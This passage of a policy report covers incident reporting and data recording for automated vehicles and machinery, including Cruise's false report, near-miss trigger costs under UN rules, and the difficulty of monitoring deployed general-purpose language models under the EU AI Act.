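Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 to correct the software. In 2024, it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, and in a separate criminal case it admitted filing a false report and paid $500,000. These sums were small for a company that lost billions of dollars in 2023, and losing its permits did far more damage. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide within days, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. The case suggests that self-reporting can work if companies expect that others will hold part of the evidence and that they will lose their permission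 to operate for filing a false report. In San Francisco, the fire service, the police and the hospital all knew something about the woman's injuries, but nobody had the job of comparing their records with Cruise's report.

### What it costs to keep the data

The on-board recorder in the UN rules is meant to give authorities evidence of this kind. According to Sidley, it stores safety-related data, protects them against manipulation, and makes them retrievable through an electronic interface. In *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, Chen and Hynd (2025) advised the British government on what the recorder should store, both for monitoring safety performance and for investigating incidents. Investigators need a lot of data about a few events, whereas monitoring requires a little data about every event, so a recorder designed for one purpose may serve the other badly.

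The main dispute was about near misses. In autumn 2025, the European Commission proposed a recording trigger based on time to collision, and the associations of parts suppliers (CLEPA) and carmakers (OICA) responded with a joint position paper and their own amendments, all listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*. Time to collision is the distance to an object divided by the closing speed. A van approaching a stopped car at 10 m/s from 15 metres away has 1.5 seconds left, and with such a trigger it would record the event even if it braked in time.

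Near misses look a lot like ordinary driving, though. The Commission tested several indicators on American driving records that contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a random crash scored as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving about 83% of the time when measured by time to collision, and 88% when measured by distance to the vehicle ahead. A trigger sensitive enough to catch most crashes would therefore also store many harmless moments.

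Suppose the trigger for saving a clip fires in 1% of ordinary minutes. A driverless van that runs 1,000 hours a year would store 600 clips, and a fleet of 40,000 would store 24 million. At 20 megabytes each, the clips would take up 480 terabytes. If storage costs $20 per terabyte a month, keeping them for a year would cost about $115,000, or $3 per van. If each clip takes a minute to watch, reviewing them all would take 400,000 hours, or a year's work for about 250 people.

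The industry's complaint about cost is thus stronger for reviewing data than for keeping them, at least if the data are short clips. An authority needs the clips to be available when a pattern appears, but it does not need someone to watch every one. Watching a random sample of one in a thousand would take only 400 hours.

The Machinery Regulation requires certain machines with self-evolving behaviour to record data on their safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year. It is debatable whether this includes a forklift whose detector stays fixed between releases. If it does, storing only the detector's output, at 100 bytes per decision, would take 3.6 terabytes for the whole fleet and cost less than $1,000 a year. Storing every image, at 100 kilobytes each, would cost about $864,000.

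The records that are easiest to keep lack the most important evidence, which is evidence of people the detector missed. The near-miss trigger has the same weakness if it relies on the detector. A sensible minimum would be to keep the full output log, clips from triggers that use a second sensor, and a small random sample of images recorded without a trigger.

The industry's other objection concerns who sees the data. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation notes that safety cases, incident reports and recordings would give plaintiffs in American lawsuits a large body of evidence. Under the draft, the system's driving "shall not cause collisions", so a company that reports a collision may be supplying proof that it broke the rule. This gives companies a reason to write as little as possible, as Cruise did. The association wants internal safety analyses protected from use as admissions in court.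 An engineer's candid first guess about a cause arguably deserves that protection, but extending it to the recordings would deprive injured people of evidence that only the company holds.

### General-purpose models

The duties described so far assume that someone can state where a system is meant to work. In March 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, published *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems*, a report covering AI systems of all kinds. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on workshops with practitioners and a literature review. They found wide agreement that monitoring after release is necessary, but the methods, and even the terms, were still immature and scattered across the field. Practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance.

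According to Rao and colleagues, one purpose of monitoring is to check that a system works as expected in real conditions. The forklifts' safety case describes what is expected, down to the light level in the aisles. A general-purpose language model has no such description, because one person may use it for homework and another for work on a forklift's brakes.

Several of the methods work less well for a general model. A drift test needs a reference sample, but the model's inputs change whenever people find a new use for it, and most new uses are harmless. A failure rate averaged over homework and brake repairs means little. Harm is also harder to trace. Suppose a warehouse technician asks the model how to adjust a brake, gets a wrong value, and the brake fails two weeks later. The model's provider has the conversation but doesn't know about the accident, and the warehouse may not connect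 the accident with the conversation. A reporting deadline that starts when the provider becomes aware of an incident may therefore never start.

The organisational duties carry over better. A provider can record which version was running on which day, name the people who may withdraw it, and report the incidents it learns about. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models adds time limits close to those in Article 73: two days for incidents involving critical infrastructure, 10 for a death and 15 for serious harm to health. It also allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model.

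For the rest, the best approach is to define a narrow domain in which the model is used. A company that builds a maintenance assistant for three types of forklift can list the permitted tasks, check a sample of answers against the manuals, and count the dangerous answers per thousand repairs. The AI Act is consistent with this approach, since a company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose takes on the duties of a provider. But the company does not control the underlying model. If the model's developer replaces it without warning, the assistant has in effect received a retrained component without an impact analysis, so the contract should guarantee advance notice and continued access to the old version.

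This approach does not help with people who deliberately misuse a general model, for instance to prepare a cyberattack. No company has defined that use, and the user will not report it. Only the model's provider can notice it, by examining what people ask for and what the model does. Such monitoring intrudes more on privacy than filming a warehouse aisle, so an authority that demands it should also specify who may read the conversations and how long the provider may keep them.
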